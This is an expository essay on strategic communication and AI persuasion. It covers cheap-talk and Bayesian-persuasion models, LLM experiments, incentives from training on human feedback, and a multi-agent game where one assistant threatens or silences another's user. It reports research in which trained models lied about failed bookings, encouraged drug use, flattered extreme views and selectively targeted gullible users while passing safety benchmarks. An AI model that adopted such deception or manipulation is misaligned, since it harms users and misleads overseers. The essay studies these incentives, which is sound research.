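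The guarantee covers only the listener's own average score. The prosecutor's investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. Both errors count equally in the judge's score, but the people she wrongly convicts would have gone free without the investigation.

### Where the guarantee fails

A listener who starts with the wrong beliefs can do worse than if the speaker had said nothing. Suppose the judge thinks that 40% of defendants are guilty, when in fact 30% are. The prosecutor can implicate two in three innocent people, and she will still think that those he implicates are as likely to be guilty as not. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts 77 and decides only 53 of the 100 cases correctly, compared with 70 if she had heard nothing.

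Faulty reasoning can do similar damage. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe several ways in which people depart from Bayes' rule. One model, due to Grether, gives the odds of guilt after hearing the evidence as

(odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β,

where strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. An α below 1 means that the judge neglects how common guilt is, and a β below 1 means that she underreacts to evidence. If the prosecutor knows her error and designs the investigation around it, the results per 100 defendants are:

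| Judge | Innocent people implicated | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Believes 40% are guilty | 47 | 77 | 53 |
| Neglects the base rate (α = 0.5) | 46 | 76 | 54 |
| Underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) | 13 | 43 | 87 |

If they heard nothing, all four judges would acquit everyone and be right 70 times. The last judge does better than the perfect reasoner because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. So irrationality does not always help the speaker, and stubbornness can protect the listener.

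Not knowing the speaker's motives can also either hurt or help the listener. Suppose the finance officer takes the assistant's figures at face value. If the bias is 0.5, the assistant reports 0.5 more than it needs, or the whole fund if that is less. The officer's average loss is then 0.167, twice what it would be if the officer ignored the assistant. But if the bias is 0.1, the trusting officer loses only about 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a suspicious officer in the best equilibrium, because a small exaggeration does less harm than a vague message.

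A listener who knows the speaker's motives may still not use that knowledge. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes as credulity people's tendency to trust messages too much even though they know what the sender stands to gain. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a speaker who wants to convince a listener that one thing causes another. The speaker needs only one causal story that fits what the listener knows to convince a naive listener, but a sophisticated listener accepts the claim only if every story that fits supports it.

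Finally, the listener must be able to ignore the message, which a program cannot do if it has to enter whatever figure another agent sends it. The guarantee also assumes that the speaker has no other way to affect the listener, so it does not protect against threats.

### What learning algorithms do

In the equilibria above, the agents have already worked out their best responses. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) tested whether two simple reinforcement learners would find these equilibria by trial and error. The game had six possible states from 0 to 1. The sender learned which message to send in each state, and the receiver learned which of eleven actions to take after each message. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

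Most runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. Where they didn't, neither learner could gain much by switching. Messages carried less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pair settled on the best equilibrium or the second best. Above 0.3, babbling was the only equilibrium. (The cutoff is not 0.25 because there are only six states.)

The pattern broke in one variation, where low states were more common than high ones. The receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored the messages, and the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect this happens because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions. The receiver had to learn from its own rewards that ignoring the sender was better, and it failed to do so.

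Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, reached a different result by pairing a learning sender with a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and best responds to it. They prove that, unless the bias is tiny, the sender never settles into any equilibrium. In simulations with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for all the highest states. Below those, its messages almost revealed the exact state, but their meanings kept changing. In each state, the sender learned to use the message for a higher state, the receiver adjusted its interpretation, and the process repeated.

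The sender and the receiver both earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. This is possible because the sender is always still learning to exploit the receiver's latest interpretation, so its messages stay informative. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that the receiver would get less information if it learned more slowly than the sender instead of adjusting instantly. Their sender also keeps experimenting, whereas Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation fade to zero, which may help explain why only Condorelli and Furlan found stable play.

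These simulations suggest that the cap on the number of messages applies only to equilibria, and that agents that are still learning can communicate more. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the cap more broadly, as a limit that no architecture can exceed.

### What language models do

Language models enter the game with habits of speech they learned elsewhere. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) gave eight models the role of the biased sender, told them the payoffs and collected 39,569 messages. The models revealed far more than the most informative equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried an average of 82% of the available information, compared with 18% in that equilibrium. (The average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.) Telling models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

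The models typically exaggerated by reporting the true state plus their bias, so a model that saw 0.50 and had a bias of 0.12 would report 0.62. A listener who took this at face value would do exactly what the model wanted. The study instead used a statistical receiver fitted to each model's messages, which learned to subtract the bias and recover the true state. How much the exaggeration misleads therefore depends on whether the listener corrects for it.

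Some models could produce the equilibrium when told how many intervals it has. The four reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, while the other four almost never did. But being vague would not have helped the sender. By the study's formula, at a bias of 0.12, a sender loses about 0.014 if the receiver recovers the exact state and about 0.050 under the equilibrium's two intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that the results do not show what these models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

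Fabrication was more common in a game where the receiver could check some claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) had five models play both sender and receiver in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. Each sender knew 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and the receiver could pay for a limited number of checks. Senders were penalized if a check exposed a lie.

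With no checks and free claims, Grok 4.1 Fast fabricated and exaggerated much more, and the receiver, GPT-5 mini, judged the facts less accurately. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, Grok largely stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable facts instead. Skill in one role did not carry over to the other. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders but a poor receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse.

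Experiments on Bayesian persuasion give the theory more support, though some of them build parts of it into their design. Li and colleagues had language models play sender and receiver in scenarios such as a courtroom and a recommendation letter, and searched for better prompts for each side in turn. This reproduced the classic results. But their method makes the sender commit to a signaling strategy in advance and requires that the receiver have reason to follow the sender's advice. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find the equilibrium, but doesn't show that models would reach it unaided.

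*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models disclosed information more as the theory predicts, and that the receiver's initial beliefs strongly affected how much a sender could gain. The same is true of the prosecutor, whose gain rises as the judge's initial belief in guilt approaches 50%, then disappears, because above that she convicts without his help.

The prosecutor also benefits from moving first. If the judge could commit to convicting only when certain, the prosecutor's best response would be to reveal everything. *Information Bargaining* (2025) examined this advantage with language models in 87 settings. Only two of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reproduced known theoretical results well enough to be used. Their play supported the view that a sender's power comes from proposing first as well as from knowing more.

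Large models are roughly Bayesian listeners. Cheng and colleagues turned historical trials from London's Old Bailey into persuasion games and gave models the evidence over three rounds, starting with either the most or the least incriminating. A perfect Bayesian would end with the same belief in either order. Large models came fairly close, and their stated beliefs correlated moderately with calculated ones. Smaller models did worse.

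A speaker may be able to exploit the listener's remaining departures from Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade simulated judges that made various reasoning errors. These models shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian judges, even when the listener was GPT-5 mini with no instructions to reason badly.

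## Why can training on human feedback reward changing the human?

The judge and the finance officer may change their beliefs, but what they want stays the same. Real people's wants change, partly in response to the systems they use. Many of those systems learn from clicks, ratings or choices, which reflect what people want at the time. A system that can change what someone wants may receive more reward by doing so than by serving their original wants.

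### When the person's evaluation can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent acts at each step, the state of the world changes, and a fixed rule sets the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the fixed rule. In its dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person has a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. An action a can change the world from s to s′ and can also change θ. The reward, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on θ because people in different cognitive states may evaluate the same step differently.

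Someone therefore has to decide which version of the person does the evaluating, and often the training method settles this without anyone making a deliberate choice. A recommender that earns a reward for each click is scored by the user as they are at that moment. Over many steps, it maximises the sum of

R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1),

where θt is the user's cognitive state at step t. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. The agent can raise the sum by choosing actions that suit the current user, or by producing a later user who is easier to please.

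In their definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence the person if every optimal policy makes θ develop differently from how it would under a policy that always does nothing. This covers influence that is only a side effect, so it is broader than an instrumental control incentive.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Each version of Bob gives these rewards:

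| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system adds up its reward over H steps, its horizon. If it does nothing, it earns 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it earns −100 for the first step, because natural Bob is still the one evaluating it, and 100 for each of the others:

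−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps, doing nothing yields more reward than influencing Bob (20 versus 0), but over three steps, influencing him yields more (100 versus 30). For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

Over ten steps, the totals depend heavily on who evaluates them:

| Who evaluates every step | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
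|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the time | 100 | 800 |

In the third row, natural Bob has a say in only one step of the policy he objects to. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states, where the agent can cause a permanent change from one to the other. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, an agent with a long enough horizon will always cause the change. The agent gives up reward once to influence the person but collects the gain at every later step.

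Language models often learn from ratings that people give after reading a response. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Carroll and colleagues liken to letting the person's final cognitive state evaluate everything. Under that rule, a system can have an incentive to influence someone even in a single step. If Bob would give the system 100 after being influenced but only 10 if left alone, influencing him earns more reward. His objection to being influenced doesn't count, because the rule uses only the rating he gives afterward.

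### Is Bob worse off?

Adding up real-time reward across steps assumes that 100 points mean the same to natural Bob and influenced Bob. Philosophers dispute that assumption even for different stages of one life. A defender of real-time reward would need it to argue that the system is right to influence Bob if influenced Bob really gets 100 per step. Letting natural Bob object more strongly when the horizon is long wouldn't help, because influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

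The same numbers fit a case that many people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired again. The two problems are mathematically identical, so any formula that uses only these numbers will give the same result for the trainer and the conspiracy theories.

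This is a problem for Ward's definition of a manipulation incentive, which requires the influence to lower the target's utility. Bob has two utilities, and the influence lowers only one of them. The model can show that an agent gains by changing someone, but whether the change counts as manipulation depends on a judgement about which version of the person should count.

### Locking in the first preferences

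It might seem safer to score everything by preferences measured at the start, because the system would then gain nothing by making the person easier to please later. If the designers measure natural Bob's preferences, the system does nothing, as he would wish.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences are measured, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him again, because his new objections would not count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Measuring preferences again every few months may not help, because someone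 the system has kept in one state may ask to stay there.

Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences can even reward it for changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though Derek, once he is a poet, scores every step at −10. Using a different evaluator or a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but leaves others.

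### Training on simulated users

These examples show what an optimal policy would do, but a real training run might never find that policy. Williams and colleagues, who built the booking assistant, tested this in four settings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with other language models that played users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and started the next round with the updated model.

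| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful desire that the user already had | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking assistance | Not admitting that a booking had failed | Lie about it, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | A harmful choice that the user went on to enjoy | Play down the risks so that the user made that choice |
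| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's views, however extreme |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, with some lapses in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Random variation in the model's replies was enough for the training method to pick up small changes that raised the ratings, even though it had no special way of searching for new strategies.

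Action advice is the closest match to Bob's case. In one conversation, a transplant patient was unsure whether to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained model suggested taking a break. The patient skipped the dose and came back feeling liberated, and the model congratulated them. In this setting, the model earned better ratings later in the conversation by changing what the user did earlier. Therapy talk and political questions don't require this, because the users already want to hear what the model tells them. Those results are evidence of harmful flattery more than of an incentive to change people.

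Williams and colleagues also let trained models write out private reasoning before they replied. Some of it was consistent with a deliberate strategy of manipulating the user. More often, the models rationalized whatever training had rewarded, concluding that the harmful reply was good for the user. This may not count as manipulation under a definition that requires intent, even though the incentive and the harm are the same.

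The experiments do not establish how long horizons affect harmful behaviour. Most of the training used horizons of one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a weak optimisation method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not demonstrate this.

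### Targeting a small minority

Most people who tell a chatbot about a drug problem probably don't reward it for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore split the simulated users in therapy conversations into a "gameable" group, who rated harmful replies highly, and a group who preferred sound advice. The model saw a short history of each user, with hints about their character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies and behave normally with everyone else.

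In one pair of test conversations, a chef named Mateo said he had been shouting at his staff and his wife and wanted to control his anger. The two conversations differed only in how his history described him. When it described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes. When it described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

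Even a group this small can matter if the model can identify its members. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. If the model cannot tell users apart, giving everyone harmful replies changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so it gets higher ratings by behaving well. If it can tell them apart, giving harmful replies only to the gameable 2% raises the average by 0.02. The gain is small, but no loss in other users' ratings offsets it.

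In further experiments, half of the users were gameable and the clues were harder to spot. Models could learn to target the gameable users based on arbitrary traits or subtle differences in their first message. They could also do this when users differed only in how they responded to the model's first reply. In some of these versions, the models had somewhat more trouble telling gameable users from the rest.

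Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person rating its reply. It can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share, such as being unable to see everything it did. Personalised assistants don't have this limit, because the memory they use to give useful advice can also help them identify which users are easy to exploit.

### Two attempted fixes

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. But they improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was for the users it had learned to exploit.

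The other fix used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of making them. One user wanted a pass to a film festival and mentioned that reading subtitles might be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed and, without mentioning the error, suggested watching a short film or a trailer before committing to a whole weekend. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never realise that this advice was a way to avoid a bad rating.

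In therapy talk and political questions, the veto caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In booking assistance and action advice, the veto missed much of the harmful behaviour, because a reply that leaves out a risk or changes the subject can look harmless.

### What simulated users can show

The researchers designed the simulated users to give good ratings for bad behaviour. In action advice, for example, a user who made the harmful choice was set up to have a good experience. The experiments show that if people rate replies this way, a simple training method can teach even a model with safety training to find and exploit the pattern. They don't show how many real people would rate replies this way, or how many would act on the advice.

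Williams and colleagues argue that the exact numbers matter less than they seem to, since 2% was enough. They give several reasons to expect some exploitable ratings from real users. People like to have their views confirmed, they often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and they cannot see what an assistant does behind the scenes. The last reason applies to everyone, so the booking results depend least on unusual users. Williams and colleagues did not test real people, partly because it would be unethical to expose them to such advice, but they point to a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues. It found that language models trained on people's feedback got better at convincing them that wrong answers were right.

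### How easily are people moved?

In the conspiracy example, influence always works. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that a failed attempt leaves Bob as he was, and that a success lasts as long as the system keeps showing him the theories. An attempt costs the system 110 points, because natural Bob gives it −100 instead of 10. A success earns it an extra 90 points at each of the n steps that remain. Trying is therefore worthwhile if

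p × 90 × n > 110.

If influence is certain to work, two further steps are enough. If it works one time in ten, the system needs at least 13, and if it works one time in a hundred, at least 123. If the effect wears off, fewer of those steps count. The incentive therefore depends on how often influence changes people's minds and how long the change lasts, both of which researchers can measure.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, were instructed to persuade by giving information.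 The effects below are relative to a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after two four-hour coaching sessions that let them study the AI's methods, they trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a professional canvasser.

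AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of these claims predicted success better than the number that were accurate. Rewarding a system for persuading people would therefore encourage it to make many claims but do little to encourage accuracy.

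When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

These people had agreed to take part in a paid study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage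 point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a long political argument. That would fit the claim in Karthik Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI's strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world. If a system's reward depended on changing users' politics, p would be high in long political arguments, which few people choose to have, but low in everyday conversations.

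Openness does not necessarily protect people, however. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds. One was better for any investor, which makes the harm from bad advice easy to establish. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. A listener who reasoned like the judge would have discounted the advice.

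Other warnings have worked better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, which reduced ChatGPT's effect on their economic misconceptions by 28%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim and showing people its instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested, although a plain label did little. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed, and warning them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Perhaps a warning helps most when it gives people a specific reason to distrust what they are about to read.

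Political opinions may also be a poor guide to how easily an assistant can improve its ratings. The booking assistant only needed users to believe one false statement until they had rated the conversation, which did not require changing their convictions. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues collected are less reassuring about this kind of brief deception. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, which is the sort of feeling that leads people to give a thumbs-up.

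## Why would an assistant manipulate one person to change what another assistant learns?

An assistant that learns from its user may gain by changing that user. It may also gain by changing another assistant's user, if that alters what that assistant learns. The theory behind this starts with one person and one assistant with the same goal.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. The AI has to infer it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the model with an example about office supplies. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot sees them and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Their shared reward is

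θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples,

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the person prefers paperclips. The robot starts out thinking that every value of θ is equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once it can learn nothing more, it does best to act as though θ were the average of its remaining beliefs.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to make whatever they like best would then infer that θ is below a half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best equilibrium, people make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). They give up a little reward to teach the robot, and because the reward is shared, neither side can gain by misleading the other.

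### The vaccine game

That changes when there are two teams. Ward keeps the robot's options but replaces the office supplies with two types of vaccine. Call the two people Maria and Omar. Each has an assistant that shares their reward, which is

θ × N₁ + (1 − θ) × N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of type-one and type-two vaccines that exist, whoever made them. Each person says which type they prefer, and each assistant then makes 90 of one type or 50 of each. In the published version of the game, Maria's assistant can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines unless Omar withholds truthful feedback.

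Suppose θ is 0.8 for Maria and 0.2 for Omar. Maria's assistant makes 90 type-one vaccines, and the rest depends on Omar:

| What Omar does | What his assistant makes | Maria's reward | Omar's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "type two", with no threat | 90 of type two | 90 | 90 |
| Says nothing | 50 of each | 122 | 68 |
| Says "type one" | 90 of type one | 144 | 36 |
| Defies the threat | All vaccines destroyed | 0 | 0 |

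If Omar says nothing, his assistant acts as though θ were a half. It expects 45 points from making 90 of either type and 50 points from making 50 of each, so it makes 50 of each. Omar does better by giving in than by losing everything, and Maria gains 32 points while he loses 22.

A lie would be even better for Maria, but only if Omar's assistant believes it. If that assistant knows about the threat, it has reason to ignore what Omar says and make 50 of each.

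Maria's assistant can gain from Omar's silence without knowing what either person wants. If Omar is equally likely to prefer either type, his honest answer leads his assistant to make 90 of Maria's preferred type half the time and 90 of the other type otherwise. Whatever Maria's θ, that is worth an average of 45 to her, compared with 50 if Omar is silent.

The threat works only if Maria's assistant can commit to carrying it out. Doing so would destroy Maria's vaccines too, so if Omar refused, her assistant would do better to back down. In an online version of the game, Ward replaces the threat with poison, which leaves Omar unable to give feedback. The outcome is the same as when he says nothing, but the assistant does not need to commit to anything and Omar does not need to cooperate.

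Ward's *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (2021) draws this as a causal path from one assistant to the other assistant's human, then to that human's assistant, and back to the first assistant's reward. Removing any link removes this incentive. For example, if Maria cared only about vaccines that her own assistant made, her assistant would gain nothing by changing what Omar's makes.

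Assistants increasingly interact with other assistants' users. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that already contact other people on a user's behalf, such as Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone, and voice agents that book restaurants.

A remedy designed for a single assistant does not stop a second assistant from influencing what the first one learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) proposes making the learning process "uninfluenceable", so that an agent's actions cannot affect which reward it learns. Omar's assistant could meet this condition and still learn the wrong thing, because Maria's assistant is the one interfering.

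### Assuming that people want similar things

As a remedy, Ward proposes the shared value prior, under which each assistant assumes that all humans have similar rewards. In the vaccine game, each assistant assumes that Maria's θ and Omar's differ by less than some small amount, ε. Maria's assistant can then learn something about Maria from Omar's answer, so it would lose information by silencing him.

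Ward finds that an ε of 1/18 or less is small enough to make manipulation a losing strategy. The number comes from comparing the assistant's options. Making 90 of type one is worth 90θ, while making 50 of each is worth

50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50.

So 90 of type one is better than 50 of each only if θ is above 50/90, or 5/9, which is 1/18 above a half. Likewise, 90 of type two is better only if θ is below 4/9. If Maria and Omar name different types, one has a θ above a half and the other below it. If those values also differ by less than 1/18, both lie between 4/9 and 5/9, so 50 of each is better for both people.

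Suppose θ is 0.52 for Maria and 0.48 for Omar, and both assistants make the assumption and hear both people. The assistants learn that Maria and Omar disagree, so each assistant makes 50 of each type, and Maria and Omar both get 100. If Maria's assistant silenced Omar, both assistants would hear only "type one" and make 90 of it, and Maria would get 0.52 × 180 = 93.6.

Ward attributes the remedy's effect to the value of observing Omar, but that value is small on average. Suppose Maria's θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and Omar's is equally likely to be anything within 1/18 of hers. They name different types in only about one game in 36. In the rest, hearing Omar doesn't change what Maria's assistant makes.

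A stronger deterrent is that Maria now benefits when Omar's assistant learns the truth. Suppose θ is 0.8 for her and 0.78 for him. If he answers honestly, his assistant makes 90 of type one, which is worth 72 to her. If he is silent and his assistant learns nothing from Maria either, it makes 50 of each type, which is worth 50 to her. This deterrent depends on the two people actually wanting similar things, not just on the assistants assuming that they do.

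### Objections to the remedy

The assumption that Maria and Omar are similar may be false, as in the earlier case where θ is 0.8 for Maria and 0.2 for Omar. If only Maria's assistant makes the assumption, it hears them disagree, concludes that both are nearly indifferent, and makes 50 of each type. Omar's assistant makes 90 of type two, and Maria gets 68 instead of 90. If both assistants make the same mistake, Maria and Omar each get 100, because making 50 of each type produces more vaccines in total. Ward argues that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the assumption, since it helps their assistants learn, but this holds only if the assumption is correct.

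Ward considers the assumption realistic in open-ended domains, citing work in psychology and AI alignment. How similar people are probably depends on the question. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) collected users' choices between pairs of interface designs and found that users split almost evenly on some pairs and were nearly unanimous on others.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on Ward's post. He argued that the remedy is temporary at best, because once Maria's assistant has learned all it can about what she wants, it gains nothing from observing Omar and can start manipulating him. Observation does lose its value at that point, but the other deterrent can remain. If Maria and Omar both strongly prefer type one, her assistant still benefits from his honest answer even when it is certain what she wants, so the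 objection applies mainly when they disagree.

Ward had listed the same problem, and replied that keeping the assistant uncertain for longer might help. The human might also be unsure what they want, or their preferences might change over time or with context. He was not sure he endorsed the shared value prior, but thought an assumption about the training environment was the right type of solution.

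Later work gives mixed support to the idea of a human who is also uncertain. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still discovering what they like. It assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can guarantee that it will recover the person's full reward. Some uncertainty therefore remains, but it may not protect anyone, because Omar's answer is valuable to Maria's assistant only if it could change what the assistant does, and it can't if the assistant already knows the best action.

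An assistant has a more lasting reason to observe someone whose preferences change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human's preferences can change every round, so the assistant has to keep watching. The paper's algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, apart from a loss that becomes negligible per round. But this guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game starts. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning when preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as they would if an assistant could influence them.

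Making Omar's feedback valuable could also lead Maria's assistant to interrogate him for as much information as possible, which Ward calls using him as an "information pump". Threats can be informative too, because whether someone gives in shows what they care about. A threat to destroy every vaccine reveals little, since almost anyone would give in, but a milder threat could distinguish people with strong preferences from people with weak ones. In some games, influencing a person will be worth more to the assistant than anything it could learn from them.

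### Can behaviour still show what a manipulated person wants?

Manipulation may also leave an observer with nothing to learn. Ward proves this from two premises:

- The manipulator can make the target behave in any way it chooses.
- The behaviour it chooses does not depend on who the target is or what they want.

If both hold, a target with different preferences would have behaved the same way, so the behaviour carries no information about the target's preferences.

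The conclusion depends mainly on the second premise, that behaviour does not vary with preferences. If that holds, the conclusion follows even if the manipulator can produce only one kind of behaviour. Poison meets this condition because the people it silences all behave the same way, whatever their preferences. The premise is stronger than Ward's informal version, in which the manipulator is indifferent about how it treats different targets. An indifferent manipulator might still choose whatever is easiest for each person, and the easiest choice could depend on what that person wants. Ward accepts that an observer who knows how the manipulator treats different targets can then learn something.

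Suppose Maria's assistant threatens only people who prefer type two. If Omar's assistant knows this, it can infer from Omar's silence that he prefers type two, and still make 90 of type two. So a manipulator facing a well-informed observer has a reason to treat everyone alike or to hide what it is doing.

Ward also remarks that manipulation need not take place, because the observer's uncertainty about whether it has is enough. However, doubt alone usually removes only some of the information. Suppose Omar says "type one", and his assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has forced him to say so. If it began with no idea which type he preferred, it should now be 91% sure that he prefers type one. If every θ was equally likely at the start, it should still make 90 of type one unless it thinks the chance of manipulation is above about 64%.

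Inferring preferences from behaviour is hard even without a manipulator. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the observer makes no assumptions about how the person turns wants into actions. The person might, like Ward's manipulated target, act the same way whatever they wanted. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule this out, because this explanation is among the simplest. The person might also want exactly the opposite and be consistently bad at getting it, which is about as simple as the sensible explanation. Observers therefore need assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. Doubt about manipulation is easier to resolve in one respect, since a record of the threat could settle whether it happened.

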